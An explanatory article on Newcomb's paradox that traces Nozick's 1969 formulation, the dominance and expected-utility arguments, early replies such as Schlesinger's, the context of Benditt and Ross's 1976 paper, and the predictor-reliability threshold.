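# Benditt and Ross's 1976 paper on Newcomb's paradox

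## What is Newcomb's problem, and what did Nozick ask in 1969?

Theodore Benditt and David Ross's short paper on Newcomb's paradox appeared in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* in 1976. It belongs to decision theory, the study of how a rational person should choose when the outcome is uncertain. The philosopher Robert Nozick first published the problem in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969).

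William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem. Nozick heard of it in 1963 from a mutual friend, Martin David Kruskal of Princeton, at a cocktail party he later called "the most consequential party I have attended", according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). He discussed the problem in his doctoral dissertation and then worked on it intermittently for years. When he published it, in a volume of essays honouring the philosopher of science Carl Hempel, he admitted that his own attempts did not satisfy him and hoped that a reader would find a solution so that he could stop working on it. Most people to whom he had put the problem found the answer obvious, but they "divide almost evenly" over what it is.

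### The game

A player faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and keeps whatever is inside. Schmidtz and Wright (2008) point out in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that Nozick's original boxes were both closed. They let the player see the $1,000 because this makes the problem easier to explain without changing its structure.

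Before the player chooses, a predictor forecasts the choice and sets up the opaque box. It puts the $1,000,000 in the box if it expects one-boxing and leaves the box empty if it expects two-boxing. The player knows these rules, the predictor knows that the player knows them, and so on.

Nozick added a rule for players who try to escape prediction by leaving their choice to chance, for instance by tossing a coin or by one-boxing if the next thing they see is blue. If the predictor foresees that a player will randomise, it leaves the opaque box empty.

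The predictor has often forecast this player's choices and, as far as the player knows, has never got one wrong. It has also forecast the choices of many other people in this game, a good number of them similar to the player. Nozick gave no percentage. He asked only that the player believe the forecast will "almost certainly" be correct, which is weaker than believing the predictor is infallible. When he restated the problem for Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a 1974 column in *Scientific American*, he suggested thinking of the predictor as a graduate student from another planet who is checking a theory of human psychology. The student measures the player's brain before making the forecast, so the forecast is based on evidence that exists before the choice.

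There are four possible outcomes:

| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick asked what the player should do. He saw a strong argument for each choice, and since the two arguments cannot both be right, he also asked the harder question of what is wrong with the bad one.

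### The case for one box and the case for two

The argument for one-boxing rests on the expected utility principle, under which a player should choose the act with the highest average value, with each outcome weighted by its probability given that act. The predictor has almost certainly foreseen the player's choice, so a player who one-boxes will almost certainly find $1,000,000, while a player who two-boxes will almost certainly find the opaque box empty.

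To turn this into arithmetic one needs a figure for the predictor's reliability, meaning here the probability of a correct forecast given the choice the player makes. Schmidtz and Wright set it at 90%, as did the philosopher of religion Craig (1987), in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*. If a dollar is always worth the same to the player, the sums are:

- One-boxing: (0.9 × $1,000,000) + (0.1 × $0) = $900,000
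- Two-boxing: (0.1 × $1,001,000) + (0.9 × $1,000) = $101,000

One-boxing wins by a wide margin, and it would still win with a far less reliable predictor.

Nozick sharpened the case with further stipulations, which Craig sets out. Suppose that everyone who had taken only the opaque box became a millionaire, while all the "shrewdies" who had taken both got $1,000. A bystander could then sensibly offer long odds that the next two-boxer will get only $1,000. If the money were paid after a delay, even the two-boxer ought to offer that bet. It is uncomfortable to take both boxes while offering odds that doing so will pay about a million dollars less than taking one box has paid everyone else.

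The argument for two-boxing rests on the dominance principle, which is that a person should choose one act over another if it is at least as good in every state of the world and better in some. By the time the player chooses, the predictor has either put the million in the opaque box or left the box empty. If the million is there, two-boxing yields $1,001,000 and one-boxing yields $1,000,000. If it is not, two-boxing yields $1,000 and one-boxing yields nothing. Two-boxing is $1,000 better in both cases, so the player does not need to know whether the million is there.

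Nozick also added details to strengthen the case for taking both boxes. The player can see the $1,000 in its box, and the far side of the opaque box is glass, so a friend standing behind it can see whether the million is there. No money appears or vanishes while the friend watches. Whatever the friend sees, the friend must hope that the player takes both boxes, and the player knows this. Later philosophers discussed this well-wisher argument in its own right.

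Nozick wrote in Gardner's *Scientific American* column that a defender of the dominance argument fully expects to leave with $1,000 and still thinks two-boxing is the better choice. He was replying to the many readers who took the argument as an attempt to outwit the predictor and objected that the predictor would have foreseen the trick, a reading he considered too simple. The defender compares the two choices within each column of the table, and if the opaque box is empty, one-boxing would have brought nothing.

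### When the two principles can conflict

In most decisions the two principles never come apart, and a little algebra explains why. Let *q* be the probability that the predictor forecast one-boxing, and suppose for a moment that *q* is the same whichever act the player chooses. The expected advantage of two-boxing is then

*q* × ($1,001,000 − $1,000,000) + (1 − *q*) × ($1,000 − $0) = $1,000

for every value of *q*. The same reasoning covers any table of this kind. If each state carries the same weight for both acts, an act that is at least as good in every state cannot have the lower average.

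A state is probabilistically independent of the acts when it is equally likely given either act. The dominant act can have the lower expected utility only when this independence fails, and in Newcomb's game it fails badly. At 90% reliability, *q* is 0.9 for a player who one-boxes and 0.1 for a player who two-boxes, so the expected utility calculation mostly compares the top left cell of the table ($1,000,000) with the bottom right one ($1,000). The dominance argument compares only cells in the same column.

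In many cases it would be foolish to choose an act just because it does better in every state. Schmidtz and Wright use a table from Nozick in which one act is worth 10 in state 1 and 4 in state 2, while a rival act is worth 8 and 3. The first act dominates. But suppose that performing it tends to bring about state 2, so that state 1 has a 20% chance after the first act and an 80% chance after its rival. The first act then has an expected value of 5.2 and the rival 7.0. Anyone who chose the first act because it dominates would be overlooking its effect on which state occurs.

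Leonard Savage's framework for decision theory did not allow this, since it gave each state a single probability. Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) gave each state a separate probability for each act, and the 90% calculation above follows his method. According to Schmidtz and Wright, Jeffrey had exposed a weakness in dominance reasoning, and Nozick then noticed a comparable weakness in reasoning from expected utility.

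The description of the states matters too. One can redraw Newcomb's table with columns for whether the predictor is right:

| | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The game and the payoffs are the same, but neither act dominates now. The states in the columns are also probabilistically independent of the acts, because the predictor is 90% reliable with one-boxers and two-boxers alike. That suggests applying the dominance principle only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, and otherwise maximising expected utility using the probability of each state given each act. This rule favours one-boxing. Nozick had proposed it in his dissertation, with some reservations because of Newcomb's example, but in 1969 he restated it in order to reject it.

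### The inherited disease

His counterexample concerns a man who knows that his father was either S or T, but not which. S died young of a painful inherited disease, and any child of S will die of it too. T did not carry the gene. According to a well-confirmed theory, the gene also produces a leaning towards scholarly life. The son must now decide between graduate school and professional baseball, and he somewhat prefers graduate school whether or not he is going to fall ill. Craig gives the values as follows:

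| | S is the father | T is the father |
|---|---|---|
| Son goes to graduate school | −20 | 100 |
| Son plays baseball | −25 | 95 |

Graduate school is 5 points better in each column, so it dominates baseball. But the states are not probabilistically independent of the acts, because choosing graduate school is evidence of having the gene. Suppose the probability that S is the father is 0.9 if the son chooses graduate school and 0.1 if he chooses baseball. Graduate school then has an expected utility of −8, and baseball 83. Under the tidy rule, the son should choose baseball to avoid the disease, even though he already either has the gene for it or doesn't.

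Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", and it is hard to disagree. The son's choice is good reason to revise his estimate of who his father was, but it cannot affect who his father was, so playing baseball does not lower his chance of dying early.

Nozick concluded that a failure of probabilistic independence between act and state is not enough to set dominance aside. The choice of principle depends on whether the act causally influences which state obtains. If it does, the player should maximise expected utility. If the state is causally independent of the act, the dominance principle may still hold, however strongly the two are correlated.

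Nozick considered whether dominance applies because the states already lie in the past, and decided that timing was not crucial. The predictor could make its forecast, the player could choose, and an assistant could then fill the opaque box based only on the forecast. The box would be filled after the choice, but the choice would have no more influence on its contents than before.

Causal independence also gives a reason to prefer the original table to the redrawn one. Suppose the opaque box is full. The predictor was right if the player one-boxes and wrong if the player two-boxes, so the act helps determine which column of the redrawn table is the actual one, even though the odds on the columns are the same for both acts. In the original table, the act is evidence about the forecast but has no influence on it. A theorist who cares about influence will therefore use the original columns,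 in which two-boxing dominates, and Nozick did favor two-boxing.

Nozick conceded in a footnote that the disease example is "not fully satisfactory". If the gene inclines people to scholarship, the son's preference for graduate school should be as good a sign of the gene as his enrolling there. He already knows his preference before he decides, so choosing baseball would tell him little more about whether he has the gene. The example needs a tendency that shows itself only in the decision, even when the son decides by calculating expected utility, and Nozick did not see how to work out the details coherently. Without such a tendency, the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 are unjustified, and the two principles no longer conflict.

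He also accepted that a parallel case cannot settle the argument alone, since whatever makes one case clear and the other puzzling might also be a reason to decide them differently. In Gardner's column he wrote that whoever offers a parallel must also explain why the hard case is harder, without appealing to anything that bears on how to decide it. His own explanation was that the predictor puts the million in the box because it believes that the player will one-box, so explaining why the money is there requires mentioning the player's act, whereas explaining who the son's father was doesn't require mentioning the son's career. Newcomb's player can therefore feel that the choice somehow affects what is in the box, even while granting that no influence runs backwards in time.

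### A predictor that sees the future

Nozick allowed an exception for a player who believes that the predictor works by looking into the future and, in some sense, watching the choice take place. Such a predictor is no more likely to be mistaken than a person standing in the room as the player opens the boxes. In that case, Nozick wrote, "there is no problem," and the player should take only the opaque box. Craig emphasizes this passage because he wants to identify the predictor with a God who foreknows free choices. On his reading, even a committed two-boxer should one-box against such a being. Nozick set aside the possibility of backward causation in his paper, though he remarked that it might be the only way to defend abandoning dominance in some cases.

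The exception depends on how the predictor makes its forecasts. The player would have reason to treat a brain-scanning student and a seer differently even if their records were identical. Schmidtz and Wright report that Nozick also found one-boxing compelling if the player knows that the predictor is never wrong, but they think he may have been mistaken about this. They imagine a predictor that has no million to give and so never fills the opaque box. Every player is told this before choosing and sensibly takes both boxes, as the predictor forecast. The predictor's record is perfect, yet one-boxing would cost the player $1,000.

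## How did other philosophers answer Nozick in the first years?

Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit published an early reply, *Newcomb's Paradox Revisited*, in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* in 1972. They recommended one-boxing and urged readers to "join the millionaire's club", according to Creature and Creator's *Newcomb's Problem*. The same journal published James Cargile's *Newcomb's Paradox* in 1975 and Benditt and Ross's paper in 1976.

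Their main argument was that the dominance principle does not apply to the game. They held that the principle is reliable only when the states are independent of the acts. Craig finds the same condition in Cargile's paper and in Doris Olin's *Newcomb's Problem: Further Investigations* (1976). Newcomb's game does not meet this condition, so on this view the argument for two-boxing fails.

Craig's version of the condition requires both causal and probabilistic independence. On the usual reading of the game, the choice does not influence the forecast, so the objection rests entirely on the requirement of probabilistic independence. Nozick had already rejected that requirement in 1969 because of his disease example. When many readers of *Scientific American* raised the objection again, he asked in Gardner's 1974 column how people who reject dominance in Newcomb's game distinguish it from the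 other cases, where dominance obviously applies even though the states are not probabilistically independent of the acts.

They can answer this counterexample with Nozick's own footnote about the disease example. If the son's preference for scholarship already tells him most of what enrolling would, the states are nearly independent of his acts, and the condition lets him reason from dominance. The condition doesn't let Newcomb's player do the same, because his choice remains strong evidence about the forecast right up to the end. But a one-boxer also needs a reason why evidence about the contents of a sealed box should guide a choice that cannot change them, and the condition doesn't provide one.

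### Is a foreseen choice free?

Bar-Hillel and Margalit also thought that the predictor threatens free will. In the passage Craig quotes, they held that the predictor's success would be evidence against the player's belief that he can choose arbitrarily between the boxes. They thought the illusion of choice would remain, however, and that "one has to behave as if free choice exists."

This explains how a player who doubts his own freedom can deliberate, but it does not favour either choice. A player who behaves as if he were free treats both acts as open. The two-boxer does that too, and then observes that the money is already in place.

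Cargile denied that there was any illusion. "The player is free," he wrote, and merely "cannot escape being 'seen' making his free choice." He treated foresight like watching a player open a box, which does not make the player open it. His remark fits a predictor that looks into the future, and Nozick himself would have taken one box against such a predictor. It fits the graduate student with the brain scanner less well, because the student sees only the earlier conditions that lead to the choice. Whether a choice that results from such conditions can be free is the old dispute about determinism.

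Nozick had discussed that dispute a year earlier in his comments for Gardner. Some readers had argued that the game is inconsistent, because near-certain prediction rules out free will and the player is supposed to make a genuine choice. Nozick thought this argument was hard to sustain, since the predictor appears to be predicting choices. He argued that prediction does not imply that earlier events cause the decision, because an uncaused decision might cause the earlier prediction, or the predictor might see ahead in time. He also argued that determinism does not imply predictability, because events could follow laws that no step-by-step procedure can compute.

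Nozick also suggested a way to make determinism less disturbing. Some philosophers held that a person knows a fact only if the fact helps cause the belief. If people can accept that facts cause their beliefs, they might also accept that facts, such as one option being better than another, cause their actions. Nozick offered this as a hint, not a theory of free action, and admitted that it was hard to extend to wrong acts, where questions of responsibility matter most.

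### The letters to Scientific American

Gardner had introduced the problem to a general audience in his column of July 1973. According to *Robert Nozick et le libre arbitre* (2026), he received a mountain of letters and took a mischievous pleasure in passing them on to Nozick, who read some 650 pages. Nozick counted the first 148 letters that tried to resolve the paradox:

| Answer | Letters |
|---|---|
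| Take only the opaque box | 89 |
| Take both boxes | 37 |
| Cheat in some way | 5 |
| The conditions are impossible or inconsistent | 13 |
| The predictor cannot exist, on pain of contradiction | 4 |

The tally covers only readers who cared enough to write. Of these, 60% favoured one-boxing and 25% two-boxing. Newcomb himself was a one-boxer, according to Slate. Professional philosophers lean towards two-boxing. According to Creature and Creator, 292 chose two boxes and 198 chose one in a survey that Bourget and Chalmers published in 2014.

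Many of the one-boxers calculated the expected value and saw no problem. William Riker, a political scientist at the University of Rochester, proposed that people who choose differently just value money differently. Nozick replied that two such people might make identical choices among ordinary gambles, which decision theorists use to measure how much a person values money. Riker's proposal also doesn't answer the dominance argument, since that argument applies to anyone who prefers more money to less.

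Other one-boxers compared Newcomb's game with easier ones. Robert Heppe of Fairfax, Virginia, wrote that it has the same structure as a game in which the player moves first and openly. A. S. Gilbert, of Canada's National Research Council, likened it to one in which the player acts first and an observer then tries to convey the act to a mind-reader in the next room, who guesses what it was. One-boxing is clearly right if the player moves first and openly, because the other side fills the box in response. But two-boxers deny that the choice influences the contents in Newcomb's game. Nozick applied to both comparisons his rule that whoever offers a parallel must explain why the original case is harder.

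Mohan Kalelkar, a physicist at Columbia University, challenged the premise that the million is either in the box or not. He suggested that, just as an electron that meets a screen with two slits does not definitely pass through one or the other, the box may have no definite contents until the player opens it. Nozick pointed out that the problem would then be very different if someone had been staring into the box through a glass side for a week, yet it does not seem very different. Someone who accepts Kalelkar's argument would still have to say what the player should do when other people can already see the money.

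Most two-boxers didn't try to explain where their opponents had gone wrong. Nozick named one exception, the economist William Bamberger of Wayne State University. Bamberger wrote that one-boxers compare the average winnings of two groups of people, when they should compare the two payoffs open to a single person. For example, if predictions are 90% accurate, a hundred one-boxers average $900,000 and a hundred two-boxers $101,000, so one-boxers do better by $799,000. But if everyone had made the opposite choice with the contents of the boxes unchanged, the one-boxers' average would have risen to $901,000 and the two-boxers' would have fallen to $100,000, because each person gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

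A one-boxer will object to assuming that the contents would have been the same, since a player who had chosen differently would probably have faced a different prediction. Nozick accordingly did not treat Bamberger's diagnosis as decisive. He thought it led back to the question of whether a single person should use probabilities that differ with the choice or only those that reflect the choice's influence. Stephen Weiss of Morgantown, West Virginia, tried to reconcile the two arguments by proposing that one maximises expectation and the other maximises correct decision. Nozick wondered why the correct decision should not be the one with the highest expectation.

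Some readers' answers depended on when the predictor made its forecast. If it had done so before they heard of the problem, they would take both boxes. If it was still watching as they began to think, they would try hard to settle on one box, and some hoped to change their minds at the last minute. Nozick remarked that they underestimated the predictor. A predictor good enough for the game would foresee the change of mind.

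Isaac Asimov, the science fiction writer, would have taken both boxes "without hesitation", for reasons unrelated to dominance. He identified the predictor with God and regarded two-boxing as a gesture in favour of free will, worth making even if it cost him a million dollars. If the box was full, he would also have shown that God is not omniscient. His argument relies on goals other than money, so it does not show which choice is better for a player who wants only money. Nozick noticed that nobody had made the corresponding argument for one-boxing, that it either wins the million or proves the predictor fallible.

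Others proposed inventive ways to cheat. Robert Pitkin, the editor of *American Legion Magazine*, imagined a player who scans the boxes and takes only those with money in them. He called this a victory for free will because the predictor had not anticipated it. Nozick asked what would stop the predictor from anticipating it. Richard Miles of Los Altos, California, suggested selling a bystander the contents of whatever one is about to choose for $10,000.

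Nozick did not think the letters had solved the problem. He wrote that publishing his paper had rid him of it for a while, but that he was now thinking about it again.

### An argument for both boxes

*A Solution to the Predictor Paradox* (1976), which its author first read to the Western Canadian Philosophical Association in Calgary in November 1975, defends two-boxing with a simple argument. The player wants as much money as possible and considers all the relevant information. The $1,000 is "there for the taking" whether or not the opaque box holds the million, so the player might as well try for both. The author also set conditions meant to answer the philosopher Isaac Levi's objection that a long run of successful predictions is not enough.

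The weak point is the definition of a rational player as someone who does X after concluding that X "will, or is likely to, lead to more money" than not doing X. A two-boxer takes "lead to" to mean "cause". A one-boxer can accept the same definition and reply that one-boxing has led to a million dollars for nearly everyone who tried it. The definition allows both readings, so it cannot decide between them on its own.

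The author admitted that two-boxing can be hard to accept, and suggested a harsher version of the problem in a note. One box still holds $1,000, but the other now holds either a certificate guaranteeing eternal happiness or nothing, and a player without a certificate faces eternal damnation. The dominance argument is unchanged, since taking both boxes still adds $1,000 in either case. The author wondered whether anyone, "including me, would have the courage to be rational." A reader could take this reluctance as evidence against the argument, or it might be a failure of nerve, brought on by stakes so high that the extra $1,000 no longer matters to anybody.

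### Rejecting the story

The early answers fall into three groups. Bar-Hillel and Margalit took one box, as did most of Gardner's correspondents. Nozick took both, and *A Solution to the Predictor Paradox* defends the same choice. George Schlesinger also defended it in 1974, on the ground that nobody can predict a voluntary choice. Olin's condition counts against the dominance argument but is not by itself a case for one-boxing. The remaining writers rejected the story. Cargile called the game "incredible", and J. L. Mackie wrote in 1977 that it "simply cannot occur".

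Some of Gardner's readers had offered physical reasons. George Fredericks, a physicist at the University of Texas, argued that the predictor would need to know about every light signal due to reach the player's eyes, and could learn this in time only with something faster than light. That is a serious obstacle to perfect prediction, but Nozick required only a predictor that is almost certainly right.

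Gardner came to reject the predictor on logical grounds. In a 1986 addendum, described in *Robert Nozick et le libre arbitre*, he compared it to a barber who shaves all and only the men in his village who do not shave themselves. No such barber can exist, because he would have to shave himself if and only if he did not. The comparison seems too strong. There is no contradiction in the predictor correctly forecasting that a player will take one box, or that a player will take both. A contradiction could arise only if the player could learn the forecast and defy it, and in Newcomb's game the forecast stays hidden until the player has chosen.

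Schmidt (1998), in *Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation*, answered Cargile and Mackie by describing a world where the game could take place. Its physics is classical and deterministic. The predictors are dwarfs far smaller than any particle humans can detect, and they measure the particles in a player's body precisely enough to forecast human behaviour 24 hours ahead. On the player's birthday they leave a cheque for £1,000 in one box and a cheque too small to see in the other. The tiny cheque, written a day before the player's deadline for choosing, is for either £1,000,000 or nothing.

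The dwarfs need slightly more than 24 hours to produce any effect on a human scale, so they cannot tell the player in time what they wrote. Nobody can use the forecast to make it false, so the contradiction never arises.

Schmidt's story also deals with the worry that no sensible player would believe in such a predictor. At first the player suspects his younger sister of a joke, takes everything, and learns at the bank that the tiny cheque is worthless. Over the following year, thousands of other people report the same game with the same pattern of winnings, and the dwarfs' letters lead physicists to a series of discoveries. By his next birthday, the player has good evidence that the predictors are what they say they are, and he doesn't take the £1,000.

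This shows that the game is conceivable, though not that anyone could play it in the actual world. Schmidt went further and argued that the player should leave the £1,000 because, for ordinary human purposes, his choice influences what the dwarfs wrote the day before. He acknowledged that other people would describe the same events without backward influence, saying instead that an earlier arrangement of particles caused both the forecast and the choice. On that account, a two-boxer can accept every detail of the story and still take the £1,000.

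## What did Benditt and Ross argue, and whom were they answering?

Beebe (2023), in *A Complete Bibliography of Publications in the British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, lists Benditt and Ross's *Newcomb's "Paradox"* in the June 1976 issue, volume 27, pages 161 to 164. We did not obtain the text of the paper, so we do not know which choice they defended or on what grounds.

Benditt and Ross were probably answering George Schlesinger, whose article *The Unpredictability of Free Choices* had appeared in the same journal in September 1974. Cargile's paper and theirs both came out after it. In September 1976, in the issue following theirs, Schlesinger published *Unpredictability: a reply to Cargile and to Benditt and Ross*, which is twice as long as their paper. The sequence suggests that all three had criticised the 1974 article and that Schlesinger was answering them together.

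We can't tell from the title of the reply which part of Schlesinger's article Benditt and Ross attacked. Schlesinger held both that the player should take both boxes and that free choices cannot be predicted, and a critic could reject either claim and keep the other. Cargile's remark that the player is free but "seen", for instance, conflicts with the claim about prediction but by itself implies nothing about the boxes. So Benditt and Ross need not have been one-boxers. The inverted commas in their title suggest that they doubted whether the paradox was genuine, but people on both sides thought the answer obvious, so this doesn't show which side they took.

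In a later paper on the problem, Craig discusses Schlesinger's argument in detail and cites other early papers from the same journal, but not Benditt and Ross's. Schmidt, who published in that journal in 1998, also answers Schlesinger without mentioning Benditt and Ross.

### Schlesinger's contradiction

Schlesinger started from Nozick's friend behind the glass, who hopes for two-boxing whatever is in the opaque box. He turned this well-wisher argument into a charge that one-boxing is not merely the worse choice but a self-contradictory recommendation. In Craig's report, the reasoning goes roughly as follows:

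1. A well-wisher is someone who always advises the player to do what is in the player's best interests.
2. A well-wisher who is intelligent and can see into the opaque box will advise two-boxing.
3. If one-boxing is the right choice, it is not in the player's best interests to follow that advice.
4. It is then not in the player's best interests to do what is in the player's best interests.

The weak point in the argument is the phrase "best interests", because the last step is a contradiction only if the phrase has the same sense both times. An act can be best given all the facts but a poor choice given what the person choosing knows. Suppose a friend somehow knows that your house will not burn down this year. The friend would want you to skip fire insurance, and you would end up richer without it. Buying it is still sensible, because you don't know what the friend knows.

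Unlike the homeowner, Newcomb's player can work out what the informed friend would advise, since the advice would be the same whether the opaque box is full or empty. It is hard to explain why the player should ignore advice he can already predict, from someone who knows more than he does and wants him to be rich.

This is awkward for a one-boxer. If the friend tells the player what is in the box, the player's choice is no longer evidence about the contents, and the expected utility principle favours two-boxing whatever the friend reports. If the friend keeps quiet, the same principle favours one-boxing. If the predictor is 90% reliable in either case, a player who listens and takes both boxes can expect $101,000, while one who covers his ears and takes one box can expect $900,000. The principle therefore implies that he should be willing to pay almost $799,000 for the friend's silence, even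 though silence cannot change what is in the box.

That is embarrassing, but it is not the contradiction Schlesinger wanted. A one-boxer can reply that players who listen and then take both boxes will hear, nine times out of ten, that the opaque box is empty, and that he would rather not be one of them. The two-boxer will answer that refusing to listen doesn't change what the player would have heard. They are then back at Nozick's original disagreement about whether evidence or influence should guide the choice.

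Robert Grandy devoted a 1977 paper, *What the Well-Wisher Didn't Know*, to the argument. Craig cites it, alongside work by André Gallois and David Lewis, on the point that it does not matter whether the forecast comes before the choice. If an assistant fills the box only after the player has chosen, as in Nozick's variant, the friend behind the glass could read the forecast instead of looking in the box. The friend would have the same reason to hope for two-boxing, as long as the choice cannot affect the forecast.

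### From the friend to free will

In his book *Aspects of Time* (1980), Schlesinger imagined asking the predictor whether, once it had sealed the opaque box, the player would lose anything by trying to take both boxes. According to Craig, Schlesinger thought the predictor would have to answer no. The predictor might believe that two-boxing "is not open" to the player, but it would still have to admit that the player would be better off taking both.

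If the predictor cannot be wrong, it is harder to maintain that the player chooses freely. Suppose the opaque box is full and a player is about to take only that box. The two boxes together hold $1,001,000, but the one-boxer must maintain that the player would not get that sum if he took both. Craig imagines an opponent replying that the player would get it, since the money was there, and that if he could not have got it, he must not have been free to take both boxes. Craig writes that this is precisely Schlesinger's reaction.

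Schlesinger held that the player chooses freely and concluded that no infallible predictor of free choices can exist. Don Locke (1978) saw the same conflict but was more inclined to deny that the player is free. He argued that once an infallible predictor has made its forecast, the player can no more make a different choice than the predictor can make a different forecast. Dennis Ahern (1979) could accept neither solution and left the paradox unresolved. Craig objects that if assuming foreknowledge leads to contradictory conclusions about freedom, Ahern ought to reject foreknowledge, as Schlesinger did.

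Craig denies that there is a conflict. In his view, God knows the forecast because it is true, and it is true because of what the player will freely do. The choice does not cause God's earlier belief, because the relation between an event and the statement it makes true is not causal. If the player were going to choose differently, a different statement would have been true and God would have believed that instead. God's belief implies that the player *will* not choose otherwise, but not that he *could* not.

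This answers Schlesinger only if the predictor's belief depends on the choice in the way Craig describes. That might hold for a God who simply knows every truth about the future, but not for Nozick's graduate student, who relies on an earlier brain scan.

Schlesinger's conclusion is also narrower than his title, because an argument against an infallible predictor does not show that free choices are unpredictable in general. A free player must be able to prove a forecast wrong, but he need not do so often, so every player could have that ability even if the predictor were right nine times out of ten. Yet Schlesinger's case for two-boxing, as Creature and Creator reports it, rested on the broader claim. If that claim meant that nobody could forecast free choices better than by tossing a coin, the expected utility principle would also favour two-boxing, and there would be no paradox. But then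 the game Nozick described could not occur, since its predictor has a long record of success.

### What should the friend hope for?

Craig's direct answer is that the well-wisher holds the wrong thing fixed when asking what would happen if the player took both boxes. Any claim about what would have happened depends on which facts we keep and which we let vary. David Lewis, a two-boxer, normally kept the past as it was. On that reading, a player who takes both boxes can truly say that he would have been $1,000 poorer with only one. Terence Horgan argued in 1981 that in Newcomb's game we should instead keep the predictor's accuracy and let the past differ slightly. On Horgan's reading, if the player were to take both boxes, the predictor would have foreseen it and left the opaque box empty. Philosophers call this kind of claim a backtracking counterfactual because it goes from a change in the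 present to a change in the past.

On Horgan's reading, the friend has no reason to hope for two-boxing. Craig goes further and thinks that hoping is out of place altogether. When the predictor has foreknowledge, the friend can tell what the player will do by looking into the box. The friend can then only rejoice that the player will take one box, if the million is there, or regret the coming mistake of taking both, if it isn't. The predictor can likewise answer yes to Schlesinger's question. The player would lose by taking both boxes, because the predictor would then never have put the million in.

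Craig's position is harder to accept if the player can see the million too. Craig says that such a player would realise what he is going to choose and would not change his mind. If he took both boxes, Craig says, the million he had seen would turn out to be "hallucinatory or in some way unreal." Two-boxers claim only that the money in the box will stay there, and to contradict them Craig has to allow that the player might be mistaken about what he saw.

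Craig's answer is also much weaker against a predictor that sometimes errs. At 90% reliability, one two-boxer in ten finds the opaque box full and leaves with $1,001,000. A friend who sees the million therefore knows that the player may still take both boxes and would collect more by doing so. The friend can hope for that outcome, as Schlesinger's friend does.

Horgan gave a reason for holding the predictor's accuracy fixed. Before deciding, the player is virtually certain that the predictor has got it right, so he should ignore possibilities in which it errs. Ellery Eells objected that this is circular, since only a player who already reasons in the backtracking way can be certain that the predictor is right whatever he chooses. Horgan replied that he was making only the weaker claim that the player's confidence does not depend on any belief about which choice he will make. That seems to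 answer the charge of circularity, but it does not persuade a two-boxer, who can share the confidence and still deny that the contents of the box would have been different if he had chosen differently. Horgan later called the debate a "hopeless stalemate."

Craig thinks Horgan conceded too much. The dispute is about how to read claims of the form "if I took both boxes", so in Craig's view neither side may defend its reading with more claims of that form. He adds Horgan's example of a game in which two-boxing leads to the player's death, which makes it disastrous to insist on the two-boxer's reading. But a two-boxer will say that if the forecast has already settled whether the player dies, taking both boxes doesn't kill him. The example makes the possible loss greater but doesn't show that the choice affects the outcome.

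### The dwarfs and the dead dwarf

Schmidt's player puts the well-wisher argument in a letter to the dwarfs who predict his choice. He asks why he shouldn't follow the advice of an imagined omniscient observer, who would see what is on the tiny cheque and tell him to take everything. The dwarfs reply that as far as they know no such observer exists, but that he is welcome to follow a fictitious one's advice if he thinks he will do better that way.

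This misses the point of the argument, which needs no actual observer. The argument is about what someone who knew the contents would want, and the dwarfs know the contents once they have written the cheque. They grant that if they could tell the player in time what they had written, he would take it all. Their advice to leave the £1,000 applies before they make their forecast. Afterwards, they say, his decision is inevitable from their perspective, and any advice would be futile. Like Craig, they leave a well-informed friend with nothing to hope for, though their reason is deterministic physics rather than divine foreknowledge.

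A grimmer version of Schmidt's story is a better test. Robots replace the friendly dwarfs, and they kill a dwarf if they predict that the player will take the £1,000. The player knows this and takes the money to buy a new car. At his trial, his lawyer argues that his genes, upbringing and circumstances led him to do it, so the act was only a symptom of conditions beyond his control. The prosecutor answers that nobody forced the player to take the money and that the player believed the choice was up to him. Schmidt expects the court to convict the player of causing the killing, even though the dwarf died the day before he took the money.

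The well-wisher argument gives the opposite result. A friend who could see the dwarf would know whether it was alive or dead, and in either case would want the player to have the extra £1,000. If the friend's preference determines what the player may do, taking the money harms nobody. Many people who would happily take both boxes in Newcomb's game will hesitate here. A committed two-boxer can still say that the court is punishing the man's callousness, since he took the money believing that doing so was associated with a death. Schmidt anticipates the reply that the player might be responsible for the killing without having caused it. He allows that a technician who programs the robots could reasonably describe the events that way, but he thinks people living with such predictors would come to say that the player caused the death.

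## How reliable must the predictor be for one-boxing to pay?

Schlesinger argued against a predictor that cannot be wrong, but the two principles conflict even when the predictor is far less reliable. Under the expected utility principle, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff once the predictor is slightly more accurate than a coin toss. This follows from the payoffs alone, regardless of what Benditt and Ross may have argued.

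### The threshold

Let *p* be the predictor's reliability, and suppose it is the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. If a dollar is always worth the same to the player, the expected utilities are:

- One-boxing: *p* × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: (1 − *p*) × $1,001,000 + *p* × $1,000 = $1,001,000 − *p* × $1,000,000

One-boxing is better when 1,000,000*p* is greater than 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*p*, which means when *p* is above 0.5005.

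| Reliability | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 51% | $510,000 | $491,000 |
| 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gave a more general threshold that allows the predictor's reliability to differ between one-boxers and two-boxers. Let *a* be its reliability with one-boxers, *b* its reliability with two-boxers, and *r* the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. In millions, the expected value of one-boxing is *a* and that of two-boxing is (1 − *b*) + *r*. One-boxing is therefore better when the average of *a* and *b* exceeds (1 + *r*)/2. When *r* is 0.001, the threshold is again 0.5005, which Lewis called "not a very high standard of reliability".

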